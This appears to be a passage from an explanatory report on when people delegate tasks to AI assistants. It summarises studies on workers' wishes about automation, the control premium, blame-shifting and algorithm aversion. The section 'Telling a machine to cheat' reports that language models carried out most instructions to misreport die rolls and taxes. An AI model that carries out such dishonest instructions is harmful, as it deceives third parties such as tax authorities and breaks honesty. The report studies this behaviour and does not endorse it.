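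The average rating was above the midpoint for 46 per cent of the tasks. Strong feelings were rare, with 7 per cent of tasks averaging 4 or more and 6 per cent averaging 2 or less. Artists, designers and media workers were the most reluctant, and only 17 per cent of their tasks scored above the midpoint. One art director wanted AI to make the workflow less repetitive but added, "No content creation."

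Shao and colleagues also had 52 AI researchers and engineers judge how well current systems could do each task. Putting the two ratings together gives four groups:

- Workers want automation and experts think it feasible: 43 per cent of tasks.
- Experts think it feasible but workers don't want it: 32 per cent.
- Workers want it but experts think it beyond current systems: 13 per cent.
- Workers don't want it and experts don't think it feasible: 13 per cent.

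The correlation between the workers' wishes and the experts' judgements was only 0.17, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. We therefore can't predict much about what workers would like AI to do from what it can do. The experts judged the systems of early 2025, and AI has improved a great deal since. Many tasks have probably moved from the last two groups into the first two, which would enlarge the set of tasks that AI can do but workers want to keep.

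Start-ups seem to pay little attention to which tasks workers want automated. Shao and colleagues matched companies backed by the investor Y Combinator to the tasks their products were for, and 41 per cent of the matches fell on tasks that workers didn't want automated. Such tasks make up 44 per cent of the total, so the companies look almost as likely to target them as if they had ignored workers' wishes. This is probably because employers buy the software.

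Workers and experts also rated how much human involvement each task needs, on a five-level scale from none to essential. They chose the same level for 27 per cent of the tasks, and workers chose more human involvement than experts for 47.5 per cent. An equal partnership was the most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations. Editors were the only group who mostly thought continuous human involvement was essential.

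Shao and colleagues describe these as the levels workers desire, but the question asked how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively". A worker who answers "considerable" may be predicting the quality of the work, and might be glad to be wrong. In that case, part of the gap between workers and experts is a disagreement about facts, which better systems could settle, and only the rest is a wish to stay involved.

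The ranking of individual tasks is the least reliable part of the study, although it is the easiest to quote. The task workers most wanted to hand over was scheduling appointments with clients, which tax preparers rated 5.00, the highest possible score. The one they most wanted to keep was tracing customers' lost baggage, which ticket agents rated 1.50. But differences between tasks account for only about 5 per cent of the variation in workers' ratings, after adjusting for characteristics such as age and attitudes to AI. The rest comes from other differences between workers and from chance.

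Chance has a large effect on the ranking. Each task received at most about eight ratings on average. Because the ratings vary so much, an average of eight is typically off by about 0.4 points by chance, while the true differences between tasks are typically only about 0.26 points. A task at the top or bottom of the list probably got there partly by luck. Shao and colleagues found a much stronger task effect, about 40 per cent, in a subset of 238 tasks, but they had chosen those tasks because the raters agreed and the average was far from the middle, so a high figure was almost guaranteed.

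The same calculation on Wheeler's published figures gives a similar result. Differences between the nine areas of life account for roughly 4 per cent of the variation in how much people want to delegate. Differences between individual tasks within an area would account for some more, but two people considering the same kind of task will usually differ much more than the average answers for two kinds of task. Developers can't work out the right amount of autonomy from the task alone, which is a good argument for letting users set it.

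Shao and colleagues recruited mainly through online work platforms and LinkedIn, and their participants were younger than the workforce as a whole. Some participants may also have understated their interest in automation because they feared an employer would act on it. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) notes that studies of this kind record what workers want AI to do but cannot show what happens once an employer has installed it.

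### Dull tasks, pointless tasks and enjoyable ones

Workers who were at least moderately in favour of automating a task could tick several reasons. In 69 per cent of cases they wanted to free up time for more valuable work, in 47 per cent they found the task repetitive, and in 26 per cent they cited stress. Workers wanted less automation for tasks they enjoyed (a correlation of −0.28) and for tasks where they feared losing their job (−0.22). Both correlations are weak. Squaring the first gives the share of variation in workers' desire for automation that enjoyment accounts for, about 8 per cent.

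*Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* (Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues, 2026) later used Shao's question to look more closely at meaning, collecting 620 ratings from 202 American workers on 171 tasks. Its measure of meaninglessness was based on the anthropologist David Graeber's theory of "bullshit jobs". It asked, for example, whether a task felt pointless and whether anything important would change if the worker stopped doing it. When a task scored one standard deviation higher on this measure, roughly the size of a typical difference between ratings, workers rated their wish to automate it 0.39 points higher on the five-point scale. They also thought it needed less human involvement.

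The people doing such tasks mostly wanted them out of the way. They preferred an AI that was fast, simple and decisive, and cared less about whether it could explain itself. That could be risky, because a task that feels pointless to the worker can matter a great deal to someone else. Processing loan applications and preparing legal documents scored high on pointlessness, but Ghia and colleagues warn that tasks like these may exist for compliance or accountability.

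AI is not especially suited to the tasks people find pointless, either. In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied the same workers and tasks, using patents to estimate which tasks AI could perform or greatly speed up. Workers linked the tasks more exposed to AI with creativity, happiness and freedom. The less exposed tasks involved relationships and meeting people in person. Patents are an indirect measure of what AI can do, and one small group of workers supplied the human ratings for both studies. But if the result is right, a developer that automates whatever is technically easiest will often automate work people like.

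Interviews give a better idea of what people want the saved time for. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (2026), a version of Claude interviewed 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries in December 2025. Claude asked what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand, and assigned each person one main wish. Three of the categories come close to relief from tedious work, though none is exactly that. The largest, at 18.8 per cent, was to have AI handle routine tasks so that the person could do better and more meaningful work. Another 13.5 per cent wanted help managing their lives, including schedules and mental burden, and 11.1 per cent wanted time for family, friends and leisure.

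Together these groups make up 43 per cent, though some people in the second group wanted help with memory or concentration more than relief from chores. Many interviewees began by talking about productivity but turned to other goals when Claude asked what they hoped it would bring them. Someone might want to automate email, for example, so they could spend the evening with their children. One German participant complained that AI had taken over the wrong things: "AI should be cleaning windows and emptying the dishwasher so I can paint."

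Half of the interviewees mentioned saving time as a benefit. Nearly a fifth said the savings could be illusory, because they had to check the AI's work or their employers and clients came to expect more. About 22 per cent worried about losing human autonomy, for instance if AI made decisions without oversight.

The study was large but not necessarily representative. Anthropic invited its own active users, who had already found a reason to keep using the product, and Claude asked about their hopes before their fears. The magic-wand question also let people set aside the risk of mistakes, so someone who wants never to handle routine email again has not necessarily agreed to let an existing agent send messages without asking.

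Anthropic (2025) interviewed 1,250 professionals recruited through online work platforms. They tended to delegate routine work and keep the tasks that defined their professional identity. All 125 creative professionals in the sample wanted to stay in control of their work, but many described occasions when the AI had made the creative decisions. One artist estimated that the AI supplied 60 per cent of the ideas.

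### Four reasons that can conflict

The effects of tedium, stakes, reversibility and personal meaning are easy to confuse because the four often go together. Renewing a library book is dull, harmless, easy to undo and meaningless to most people, so all four favour delegation, and a person's choice to delegate it doesn't show which one mattered. The rule from the flight example helps to separate them. Tedium raises the value of the time saved, because people will pay more to avoid an unpleasant hour than a pleasant one. Higher stakes increase the loss from an error, and reversibility reduces it. Personal meaning falls under the value of choosing for oneself, though it also includes the value of doing the work.

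The evidence is strongest that tedium and meaning affect which tasks people want to hand over. Workers in Shao's study often gave repetitiveness as a reason for wanting automation. Higher pointlessness ratings predict a stronger wish to automate, and fear of a less fulfilling life is associated with a weaker one. The evidence on stakes is mixed. People wanted less automation in both areas of health, but Wheeler and colleagues found no separate effect of how much a task affects the respondent's own long-term well-being or identity, or the well-being of people they care about. Their model compares tasks within the same area, so it doesn't capture differences between areas such as health and travel. The question about the respondent's own well-being or identity also combines stakes and meaning.

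None of these studies measured reversibility. The nearest evidence is the shopping survey, in which somewhat more people were willing to let an agent buy if they had a right of return. Cases in which the reasons conflict are therefore useful, even where the evidence on them is indirect.

### A condolence letter

Whether people want to delegate a task depends on more than its difficulty and financial risk. A letter to a bereaved friend, for example, can be hard to write, and many people put it off. No money is at stake, and an assistant can produce a graceful letter in seconds instead of the half hour it perhaps takes a person, but it still isn't an obvious task to delegate.

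Research suggests that many people would object to the use of AI for personal messages. *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* (Claessens, Veitch and Everett, 2025) examines how people judge others who use AI for tasks ranging from computer code to love letters, apologies and wedding vows. According to the University of Kent, the six studies had nearly 4,000 British participants, who judged people more harshly for using AI for personal messages than for practical tasks. Participants saw those who used it for personal messages as less caring, less authentic, less trustworthy and lazier, even when the senders had finished the messages themselves and were honest about using AI.

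Recipients seem to want evidence that the sender made an effort. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), a reader of a partly AI-written letter of encouragement said, "I just wanted some words of encouragement in their own voice." One reason, according to *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025), is that people learn less about a sender's moral character from a message labelled as AI-assisted. Guidance for doctors writing to bereaved families, summarised in *Impact of the condolence letter on the experience of bereaved families*, recommends a short handwritten letter with a personal touch. Writing by hand shows that the doctor took the time, even though it doesn't change what the letter says.

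A sender who doesn't mention using AI probably won't be judged for it. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) reports that people still form overly positive impressions of others from their written messages, despite widespread AI use. But the sender may still feel guilty. In five experiments described in PsyPost's *Psychology shows why using AI for Valentine's Day could be disastrous*, people who imagined having AI write a heartfelt message to someone close to them felt guiltier than those who imagined writing it themselves.

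These studies measured judgements and feelings about using AI, not whether people would delegate a condolence letter, and their participants mostly responded to imagined situations. Still, they suggest that better software won't persuade people to hand over such a letter. If the letter would take $15 worth of time and the writer would pay $50 to have written it personally, delegating it fails the rule even if the assistant never makes a mistake.

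### A tax return

Few people would miss doing their taxes. The work is tedious and has little personal meaning, which favours delegation, but a mistake can be expensive and only partly reversible. A taxpayer can usually file a correction but may still owe interest or a penalty.

Suppose an assistant saves a taxpayer six hours on a return, and the taxpayer values each hour at $30, for a total of $180. A 5 per cent chance of a $2,000 mistake adds an expected loss of $100, and checking the return takes $60 worth of attention. The total cost is $160, so the taxpayer delegates, but gains only $20. If the error rate rises to 7 per cent, the cost is $200 and the taxpayer keeps the job. If it falls to 2 per cent, the cost is $100 and the gain from delegating grows to $80. Greater accuracy therefore affects the decision here, although it didn't for the letter.

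Wheeler's survey did not include filing taxes. Its finance tasks, such as budgeting and managing credit, had middling scores and an unusually large share of people at both extremes, as one would expect if the decision is close and people estimate the risk differently. In Shao's data, tax preparers wanted to hand over all their scheduling, while accountants gave preparing and examining financial records an average of only 1.75. The contrast is suggestive, but both averages are shaky because they come from few raters. Accountants may also be protecting their jobs or professional identity, a motive that people filing their own taxes don't have.

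The natural compromise is limited delegation, in which the assistant collects the documents and completes the form while the taxpayer checks and files it. But checking a return properly means going back to the original figures, which saves the taxpayer much less time. A taxpayer who only glances at the total makes the final decision in name only and still bears most of the risk.

### A message to a landlord

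Wheeler and colleagues open their paper with an imaginary woman who approves, with one tap, an AI-drafted reply to her landlord. The example fits their results, in which communication had the largest share of answers handing over the entire task, at 25 per cent. The penalty that Claessens and colleagues found for personal messages should be small here, because a tenant asking when the plumber is coming doesn't need to sound caring.

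Now suppose the message gives notice that the tenant is moving out. It is just as dull to write and no more personal, but it may end the tenant's right to the flat, and the tenant can't unsend it. Those differences in stakes and reversibility would explain why a tenant might let an assistant send the first message without asking but not the second. A product with a single permission for "sending email" can't let the tenant treat the two messages differently. Wheeler's respondents rated "drafting messages, emails, or daily chat responses" as one task, so their answers can't show how many people would want to.

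Messages are also much quicker to check than tax returns. A tenant can read four sentences in a few seconds, so they may as well approve even the question about the plumber, while checking a tax return thoroughly could take an evening. People may therefore insist on approving every message and barely look at the return, although a mistake in the return could cost them far more.

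## The value of deciding for oneself, and the wish to pass on responsibility

The traveller in the flight example would pay $5 to keep the choice of flight. That figure is hypothetical, but economists have run experiments to measure how much people will give up in earnings to make a decision themselves. They call this amount the control premium. In other experiments, people give decisions away because they don't want to answer for the result. An assistant that decides for its user removes control but may also remove some of the blame, so the same person can have a reason to delegate and a reason not to.

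### Betting on oneself

In *The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014), participants chose between a bet that paid off if they answered a quiz question correctly and one that paid off if a partner answered a different question correctly. The procedure comes from an earlier version of the paper (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2012). Participants, mostly students at the University of Delaware, saw each question for 15 seconds and estimated the chance that they or their partner would get it right. Accurate estimates earned them more money on average, and they didn't yet know that bets would follow. They then made ten choices between bets that paid $20. The screen showed their estimates but not the questions.

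Asking for the estimates first separates the desire for control from overconfidence. If participants think they are cleverer than their partners, their estimates already reflect this, and they would bet on themselves just to earn more. Betting on themselves is evidence of a control premium only when their own estimates favor betting on their partners.

Suppose a student thinks she has a 50 per cent chance of answering her question correctly and her partner has a 55 per cent chance. By her own estimates, a bet on herself is worth $10 on average and a bet on her partner $11. If she bets on herself anyway, she is paying $1 for control. If she thought her partner had a 65 per cent chance, control would cost $3, and she might bet on her partner instead. The price at which she switches is her control premium.

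In the published results, participants bet on themselves in 64.9 per cent of the decisions. They would have done so in 56.4 per cent if they had cared only about money and acted on their own estimates. The average participant was willing to give up between 8 and 15 per cent of the expected earnings from the bets, an amount given as $0.62 to $1.19 in the 2012 version. The lower figure assumes that anyone who never bet against their own estimates would give up nothing.

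People varied widely around these averages. In the 2012 version, Owens and colleagues could estimate a switching price for 69 participants. By the stricter method, 45 of them had no premium, 18 had a positive one that averaged about $3, and six gave up money to avoid relying on themselves. Freundt, Herz and Kopp, in *Choosing (not) to choose*, used a different method and found that a majority valued having the choice, while a substantial minority disliked it. The two experiments differ in how many people valued control, but in both, some people preferred not to choose.

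Participants also considered what control would cost them. When their two estimates differed by more than 20 percentage points, control cost more than $4, and they almost always took the better bet. Most of the decisions that went against their estimates came when the two estimates were close.

People may prefer to bet on themselves partly because they know less about a partner and dislike the uncertainty. To test this, Owens and colleagues told some participants how confident their partner was, and told others both that and the partner's score on an earlier quiz. The average individual premium did not fall as participants learned more. But when all the choices were pooled, the best-informed group showed almost no preference for betting on themselves, partly because a few of them repeatedly bet on their partners. Each average was based on fewer than 30 people, so the experiment can't rule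 out that uncertainty explains part of the premium.

### Putting a price on the decision itself

The outcome of a quiz bet depends on ability, and people may enjoy betting on their own. Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz removed ability from the decision in an experiment published in 2014. They studied the intrinsic value of decision rights, which is the value people place on having the right to decide, apart from anything it helps them earn.

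Each participant in the role of "principal" began with the right to run an imaginary project. Whoever ran it picked one of two versions and an effort level. Effort was a number, paid for in points, that equalled the percentage chance that the project would succeed. The principal could pass the project to another participant, the "agent", by naming the lowest effort they would accept from the agent. The agent had already chosen an effort level, which the principal could not see, and took over only if it was at least that high.

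In one of the ten games, success paid the principal 220 points under the principal's favourite version and 190 under the agent's, while failure paid 100 points in either case. If the principal keeps the project and chooses an effort of 60, which costs 36 points, there is a 60 per cent chance of ending up with 184 points and a 40 per cent chance of 64, for an average of 136. If an agent takes over, chooses an effort of 40 and picks his own favourite version, the principal pays nothing for effort and has a 40 per cent chance of 190 points and a 60 per cent chance of 100, which also averages 136.

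A principal who cares only about average earnings should therefore accept any agent whose effort is at least 40. A principal who insists on 60 turns down agents who would bring in up to 154 points on average, so control must be worth about 18 points to that principal. This is 13 per cent of what the principal earns by keeping the project, or about one Swiss franc.

However, a principal might also demand high effort for other reasons, such as an attitude to risk or to the agent's earnings. The second part of the experiment addressed these. The computer turned each principal's choices into two gambles, one with the payoffs from keeping the project and one with the payoffs from an agent who just met the minimum. Principals then stated how much guaranteed money they would accept in place of each gamble. The gambles came in random order with no mention of the project, so neither involved any control.

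By naming the minimum, a principal in effect rated delegating and keeping control as equally good. If the principal then valued the delegation gamble more highly once neither option included control, the difference must be the value of control. Overconfidence can't explain the difference, because success depended on the effort level and a roll of the dice. On average, principals valued the delegation gamble about a sixth more highly. In half of the games the payoffs were twice as large, and the value of control was larger in those games too.

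### Handing over the blame

People wish to pass on a decision when the decision will hurt somebody. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) put participants into groups of four with 20 points to divide. The first person could choose a fair split of five points each, or an unfair one that gave the first and second persons nine each and the other two one each. The first person could also leave the choice to the second, who earned the same as the first under either split and so had the same temptation to choose the unfair one.

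In some sessions, one of the two people who stood to lose could then spend one point to deduct up to seven points from the others. These deductions measure whom people blame. A first person who chose the unfair split lost 4.27 points on average. When the first person delegated and the second person chose that split, the first person lost only 1.31 points on average and the second lost 3.96.

Participants seem to have expected this. When nobody could punish, 17 per cent of first persons delegated, compared with 56 per cent when punishment was possible. Delegating also earned them the most, an average of 5.93 points, against 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for the unfair one. When other participants played the game ten times, delegation rose from 53 per cent in the first five rounds to 66 per cent in the last five, and the receivers did not learn to punish delegators more heavily.

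The 17 per cent who delegated when they were safe from punishment are harder to explain, because choosing the unfair split themselves would have earned them more on average. They may have wanted to avoid guilt. But they were only about six people, so the experiment is much stronger evidence that people delegate to avoid being blamed by others than to avoid blaming themselves.

Bartling and Fischbacher suggest that people assign responsibility according to how much each person's action raised the probability of the bad result. In this game, the probability of an unfair split was about 39 per cent before anyone acted, based on what participants actually did. Delegating raised it to 40 per cent, and the second person's choice raised it from there to 100. On this measure, the delegator bears only about 2 per cent of the responsibility. In fact, the other players gave delegators about a quarter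 of the pair's total punishment, so they still held delegators partly responsible.

In one version of the game, the first person could delegate the decision to a computerised die, which chose the unfair split with a probability of 40 per cent. If it did, the first person lost 2.98 points, compared with 4.64 for choosing the unfair split directly. Delegating to the die removed about a third of the punishment, compared with about two-thirds for delegating to a person. An AI assistant is somewhere between a die and a person, since it weighs options as a person does but can't lose money. If people regard it as a sort of die, a manager who lets an assistant pick which employees to lay off will escape less blame than one who hires a consultant to do it.

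A person who delegates a kind decision can also receive less gratitude for it. *Delegation to Humans and Algorithms in Financial Decision Making* (2026) describes a game in which one participant decides whether to lend money to another, who then decides whether to repay. Borrowers were less likely to repay when the lender had delegated the decision, and less likely still when the delegate was an algorithm rather than a human. The borrowers explained that the lender seemed to have made little effort, which people also disliked about AI-written personal messages.

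### Telling a machine to cheat

A person can also use delegation to avoid guilt, by leaving the dishonest details to somebody else. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) tested this with a standard game. Participants rolled a die ten times in private and received one cent for each point they reported. An honest person would earn about 35 cents, and one who always reported a six would earn 60.

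Köbis and colleagues randomly assigned 597 people to report die rolls themselves or to have a machine report for them. Those with a machine instructed it in one of three ways, which differed in how explicitly they had to ask if they wanted false reports.

| Who reported, and on what instructions | Share of participants who were honest |
|---|---|
| The participant, without a machine | 95% |
| A machine, with a rule for what to report after each possible roll | about 75% |
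| A machine trained on one of three sets of example reports, which the participant chose | about 50% |
| A machine with a dial that the participant set between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

A participant who writes a rule to report a six after rolling a two can't easily deny having asked for a lie. Participants can ask for the same thing without mentioning lies by turning a dial towards profit. Some may not have thought through what the dial would do, which makes it an easy way to cheat. The pattern remained when the researchers labelled the ends of the dial "not prioritize profit at all" and "fully prioritize profit".

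In another experiment with 801 people, participants in the machine groups could delegate or report for themselves. Köbis and colleagues predicted that more people would delegate when the method was vaguer, which would be expected if people delegate so they can cheat with a clear conscience. But about half of the participants delegated whichever method they had. The experiments therefore show that delegation makes people less honest, but not that people delegate to avoid guilt.

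A product's design can affect how much cheating people request more than whether the delegate is a machine. When participants wrote their instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and there was no clear evidence that they did so more often with machines than with people. In a similar game about declaring income for tax, participants asked for slightly more cheating from machines. An assistant that accepts a goal such as "get me the biggest refund" resembles the dial more than the written rules, so its users may end up with a false tax return they didn't explicitly request.

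People were much less likely than language models to follow these instructions. In the two games, people carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat fully, although refusing cost them money. Four language models carried out about 95 per cent of such instructions in the die game and 60 per cent in the tax game. The most effective remedy was an explicit ban on the particular kind of cheating, added to the user's message. Newer models have replaced all four, so these percentages are weak evidence about current assistants.

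### When the delegate is an AI

The evidence above doesn't settle whether people pay more to keep a decision from an AI than from another person. *Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025) offers the most direct comparison, using two paid laboratory experiments, one on hiring and one on forecasting. Both experiments asked the same participants how willing they were to delegate to an AI and, separately, to a human. Participants delegated too little to both, even after learning that the agents performed better than they did, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI. In the lending experiment, lenders also handed the decision to an algorithm more readily than to a person.

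People therefore seem less reluctant to delegate to an AI than to another person. But these two studies concern willingness to delegate, and a precise comparison would need to measure how much people would pay to keep control with each kind of agent. One plausible reason is that delegating to a person means being subject to that person's will, while a machine in a laboratory has no interests of its own. A shopping assistant may be different, because it belongs to a company that might profit from steering the purchase. Users who suspect this could be as reluctant to delegate to it as to a human salesperson.

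People's willingness to delegate also depends on what the algorithm is designed to do. *trust in interactions with ai systems*, a summary of research with Lara Suraci, Robin Cubitt and Chris Starmer, describes an experiment in which people could let an algorithm choose between lotteries for them. Most were happy to delegate from the start if the algorithm picked the lottery with the highest average payoff. Noticeably fewer delegated to one designed to infer their preferences from earlier choices. An assistant that picks a jacket for someone has to make a similar inference, so experiments with a right answer may overstate how willing people are to delegate matters of taste.

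Wanting control is easy to confuse with distrusting the machine. In the delegation rule, distrust raises the expected loss from errors, while a wish for control raises the value of choosing. A traveller who distrusts the assistant should therefore delegate once it has a good enough record, but one who wants control may still refuse even while admitting that it picks better flights. The two motives can be hard to separate, as in *Choose Your Agent* (2026), where participants in a negotiation game preferred an AI that advised them to one that negotiated for them, although they would have earned more by letting the AI negotiate. The paper calls this a control premium, but the instructions deliberately did not reveal how well the AI performed, so participants may just have doubted its ability. Their explanations included both "I still have full control" and "I don't trust AI bots".

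Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf deal with this better, because their participants were told that the agents performed well and could choose a human instead. If distrust of AI were the main obstacle, people should have preferred the human. Still, some participants may not have believed that an agent was better, or may have thought themselves an exception. The cleanest design would combine this comparison with the one in the quiz experiment by asking people to estimate the AI's chance of success and their own before they choose.

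### From a quiz bet to a flight booking

It is tempting to explain consumers' reluctance to let AI agents buy things by pointing to the control premium. The argument needs all of the following premises:

1. People pay to keep decisions, even when they don't doubt the delegate's ability.
2. They do so when the delegate is an AI.
3. The premium is still significant when the stakes are larger than in a laboratory.
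4. It applies to ordinary chores as well as to unfamiliar tasks.
5. It is large enough to outweigh the time an assistant saves.
6. It explains the reluctance better than distrust or lack of interest does.

The experiments support the claim that people pay for control, though many pay nothing. The claim about AI is also reasonable, though the effect is smaller than for human delegates. The other four premises are much less certain.

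The stakes in the quiz experiment were small, with average expected earnings of about $8 from the chosen bet. A fixed premium of about a dollar would hardly matter to a traveller who would save $20 worth of time, but the premium is unlikely to be fixed, because it grew when Bartling, Fehr and Herz doubled the payoffs. A premium of 8 to 15 per cent of the $300 ticket would be $24 to $45, and the traveller would refuse even a perfect assistant. But the full ticket price is not quite the right base, because the traveller gets to Denver either way and the choice affects only whether the flight is a good one.

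If a good flight is worth $50 more to the traveller than a poor one, the same percentages give a premium for choosing of $4 to $7.50. In the original example, with a 3 per cent error rate, the traveller delegates as long as choosing is worth less than $7. That threshold falls within the range, so the laboratory results are compatible with either decision. Nobody has shown that percentages measured with $20 bets hold for a $300 purchase.

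Unfamiliar tasks may also exaggerate the premium. The quiz consisted of logic puzzles, mostly from a book of Mensa quizzes, and people can take pride in backing themselves to solve one. Few people take the same pride in reordering batteries. But some everyday choices, such as a gift or a holiday, mean much more to people than a puzzle does, so the premium for those choices could be higher than any measured in the laboratory.

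After both doing the task themselves and delegating it, 74 per cent of participants in the ordinary-language experiments by Köbis and colleagues said they would rather do it themselves next time. This may not mean that people want control even over dull chores, because the task was to report a die roll, which takes only seconds. The preference was also strongest among honest participants, who may have worried about what somebody else would report in their name.

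The most serious gap in the argument is that these experiments show people will give up a little money for control, but not that they will give up hours of their time. In the quiz experiment, participants had to answer all of their own questions whichever bet they chose, so relying on the partner saved them no work. Delegating did save effort in the project game, but that effort was a deduction from the principal's points rather than actual work.

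In the tax example, the taxpayer gains only $20 by delegating at a 5 per cent error rate, so even a modest wish for control could reverse the decision. At 2 per cent, the gain is $80, and control would have to be worth more than that to reverse it. In the quiz experiment, too, control mattered most when the options were close. A control premium can therefore delay the use of a mediocre assistant for years but have little effect on the use of a very good one.

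The surveys seldom separate a wish to choose from distrust, lack of interest or fear of losing money. The answers collected by Wheeler and colleagues also showed that people can want control and still accept help. People in the laboratory studies paid a premium to make the decision themselves, which gives them no reason to turn down help with the work leading up to it.

People may be satisfied with partial control over a decision. Estache (2025) describes an experiment in which participants could be paid for their own answer, for a partner's answer, or for whichever of the two a random draw selected. They preferred their own answer to the partner's, as in earlier experiments, but showed no such preference when the alternative was the random draw. Unlike ordinary delegation, the draw gave participants a 50% chance of relying on themselves and didn't require them to hand the decision to a specific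 person. Either difference could explain the result.

A product that asks for approval before it pays gives the user more control than that, for little effort. In the flight example, reading the final details takes $3 worth of attention, so a traveller who would pay $5 to keep the final say should want the approval step even if the assistant never made a mistake.

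## Whether trust in a machine's advice carries over to letting it act

An assistant that has to ask before it pays is still partly an adviser, because the user can reject what it proposes. Researchers who study trust in machines mostly ask whether people will rely on a computer's advice, such as a forecast or recommendation, and seldom whether they would let the computer carry out the decision. Even on advice, the results of the best-known experiments seem to conflict. In some, people abandon a program that forecasts better than they do, while in others they prefer a computer's advice to a person's.

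### Abandoning a better forecaster

Algorithm aversion means avoiding a machine's judgement even when it does better than people, especially after seeing it err. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) demonstrated this in five experiments. In the first, 361 participants played a business school admissions officer. They used real application files to predict how well former students had done compared with their classmates, on a scale from 0 to 100. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same information.

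Participants could earn a dollar for each of ten predictions that came within five points of the truth. Beforehand, they had to choose whether to use their own predictions or the model's for all ten. Some had first gone through 15 practice cases, in which they saw the model's errors, their own errors or both, while others had no practice.

*An example data analysis* reproduces the results from the original data. Among people who had never seen the model's predictions, 116 of 181 (64 per cent) chose the model. Among those who had seen them, 44 of 180 (24 per cent) did. Seeing their own errors made almost no difference to people's choices.

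The model's predictions were off by 22 points on average and the participants' by nearly 27, so using the model would have earned participants $1.78 rather than $1.38. Across all five experiments, 83 per cent of the people who saw both sets of practice predictions saw the model do better. The aversion to the model also appeared when the alternative was another participant's predictions, so pride in one's own judgement can't be the whole explanation.

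Part of the loss of confidence was justified, because people had expected far too much of the model. In an experiment on ranking the 50 American states by airline passengers, participants without practice expected the model to get 30 ranks exactly right, but it got about six. They also expected to get about 17 right themselves and got two. People who saw their own results halved their estimate of their own performance but did not become significantly less likely to bet on themselves.

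The effect also depends on the size of the errors. *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* reports that it disappeared as the AI's previous error, which participants were told about, became smaller. Whether people believe an algorithm can improve may matter too. Dietvorst and colleagues found that participants thought people were better than the model at learning from mistakes. *Preventing algorithm aversion (2025)* describes five later experiments, with 1,167 participants, in which people used algorithms more when they were labeled as learning. An assistant that makes few mistakes and visibly improves may therefore lose less trust than the admissions model did.

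### A small right to adjust

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) then looked for a remedy. They asked 288 people to predict high-school students' results on a maths test, again on a scale from 0 to 100, and told them that the model missed by 17.5 points on average. The share of participants who chose to use the model was 32 per cent when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged and 76 per cent when they could move each forecast by up to 10 points.

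How far people could adjust a model's forecasts hardly affected whether they used it. In a second experiment with 816 people, 47 per cent used the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, compared with 71 per cent when they could move them by up to 10 points, 71 per cent with a limit of 5 and 68 per cent with a limit of 2. Two points is small next to a typical error of 17.5, so people can't have valued the option mainly as a way to correct mistakes. Those with a two-point limit moved the forecasts by only 1.3 points on average.

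People who could adjust the model made smaller errors overall because more of them used it. In one experiment, being able to adjust forecasts raised use of the algorithm's from 46 to 69 per cent, and use of another person's by almost as much, from 21 to 41 per cent. People therefore want some control whether the forecasts come from a machine or a person, which fits the evidence that they will pay to keep control.

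Other remedies may be weaker. *Interaction Context is Key (2025)*, a meta-analysis of 32 experiments on reducing algorithm aversion, found an average effect size of 0.23. That is small by the usual conventions, and a jump from 32 to 76 per cent is several times larger.

### Preferring the machine's advice

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found the opposite preference. In the first experiment, 202 people guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph, then guessed again after receiving advice. The advice was 163 pounds for everyone, one pound off the true weight. Some participants believed it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people in an earlier experiment.

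The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice. Someone who first guesses 143 pounds, is advised 163 and changes to 153 has moved halfway, which scores 0.5. The average was 0.45 for advice from the algorithm and 0.30 for advice from people. Participants also favored the algorithm's advice when they forecast the popularity of songs and predicted whom someone would find attractive. Logg and colleagues asked other researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and those researchers expected people to prefer human advice.

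This preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. National security professionals who made forecasts regularly gave the algorithm less weight than ordinary participants did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

### Why these results don't conflict

The experiments measured different things. Logg's participants hadn't seen the algorithm make a mistake, and they compared it with strangers. In the admissions experiment, most of the participants who hadn't seen the model at work also preferred it. Choosing the model there was closer to delegating than to taking advice, because its predictions would count without any review. In the photograph experiment, people kept the final answer and could move it as far towards the advice as they liked.

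*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) cites 2019 work by Noah Castelo, Maarten Bos and Donald Lehmann as evidence that people may be less willing to rely on algorithms for subjective tasks. Logg's results on predicting attraction don't contradict this, because the participants were estimating somebody else's opinion, which has a right answer, rather than asking an algorithm what they themselves would like.

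One person could show all four patterns. Suppose the traveller to Denver asks an assistant whether the fare will fall. She has never used the assistant before, and she gives its forecast more weight than she would a stranger's. When the fare rises instead of falling as forecast, she no longer wants the assistant to decide alone when to buy. She would still use its forecasts if she could overrule them. She asks a friend, rather than the assistant, which part of Denver she would enjoy.

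Meta-analyses support this reading. One of them, *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, pooled 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants, according to MIT Sloan. People preferred AI by an average of 0.27 standard deviations when they thought it was more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment. Otherwise, they preferred humans by 0.50. The traveller's question about fares meets both conditions for preferring AI, but her question about neighbourhoods calls for personal treatment.

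*Not all AI is created equal (2025)* combined 440 results from two decades of experiments and found a small average aversion to AI, of 0.21 standard deviations. If responses follow a bell curve, the typical response to an AI would be less favourable than about 58 per cent of the responses to a human. The paper argues that consumer resistance is changing rapidly and often results from how researchers study it. The 20-year average is therefore a poor guide to how people see the assistants of 2026.

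### When the mistake comes before the check

People can see and adjust a forecast before anyone acts on it. When an agent acts on its own, they have to undo its action afterward to correct it, which works only if they notice in time and the airline, shop or recipient cooperates.

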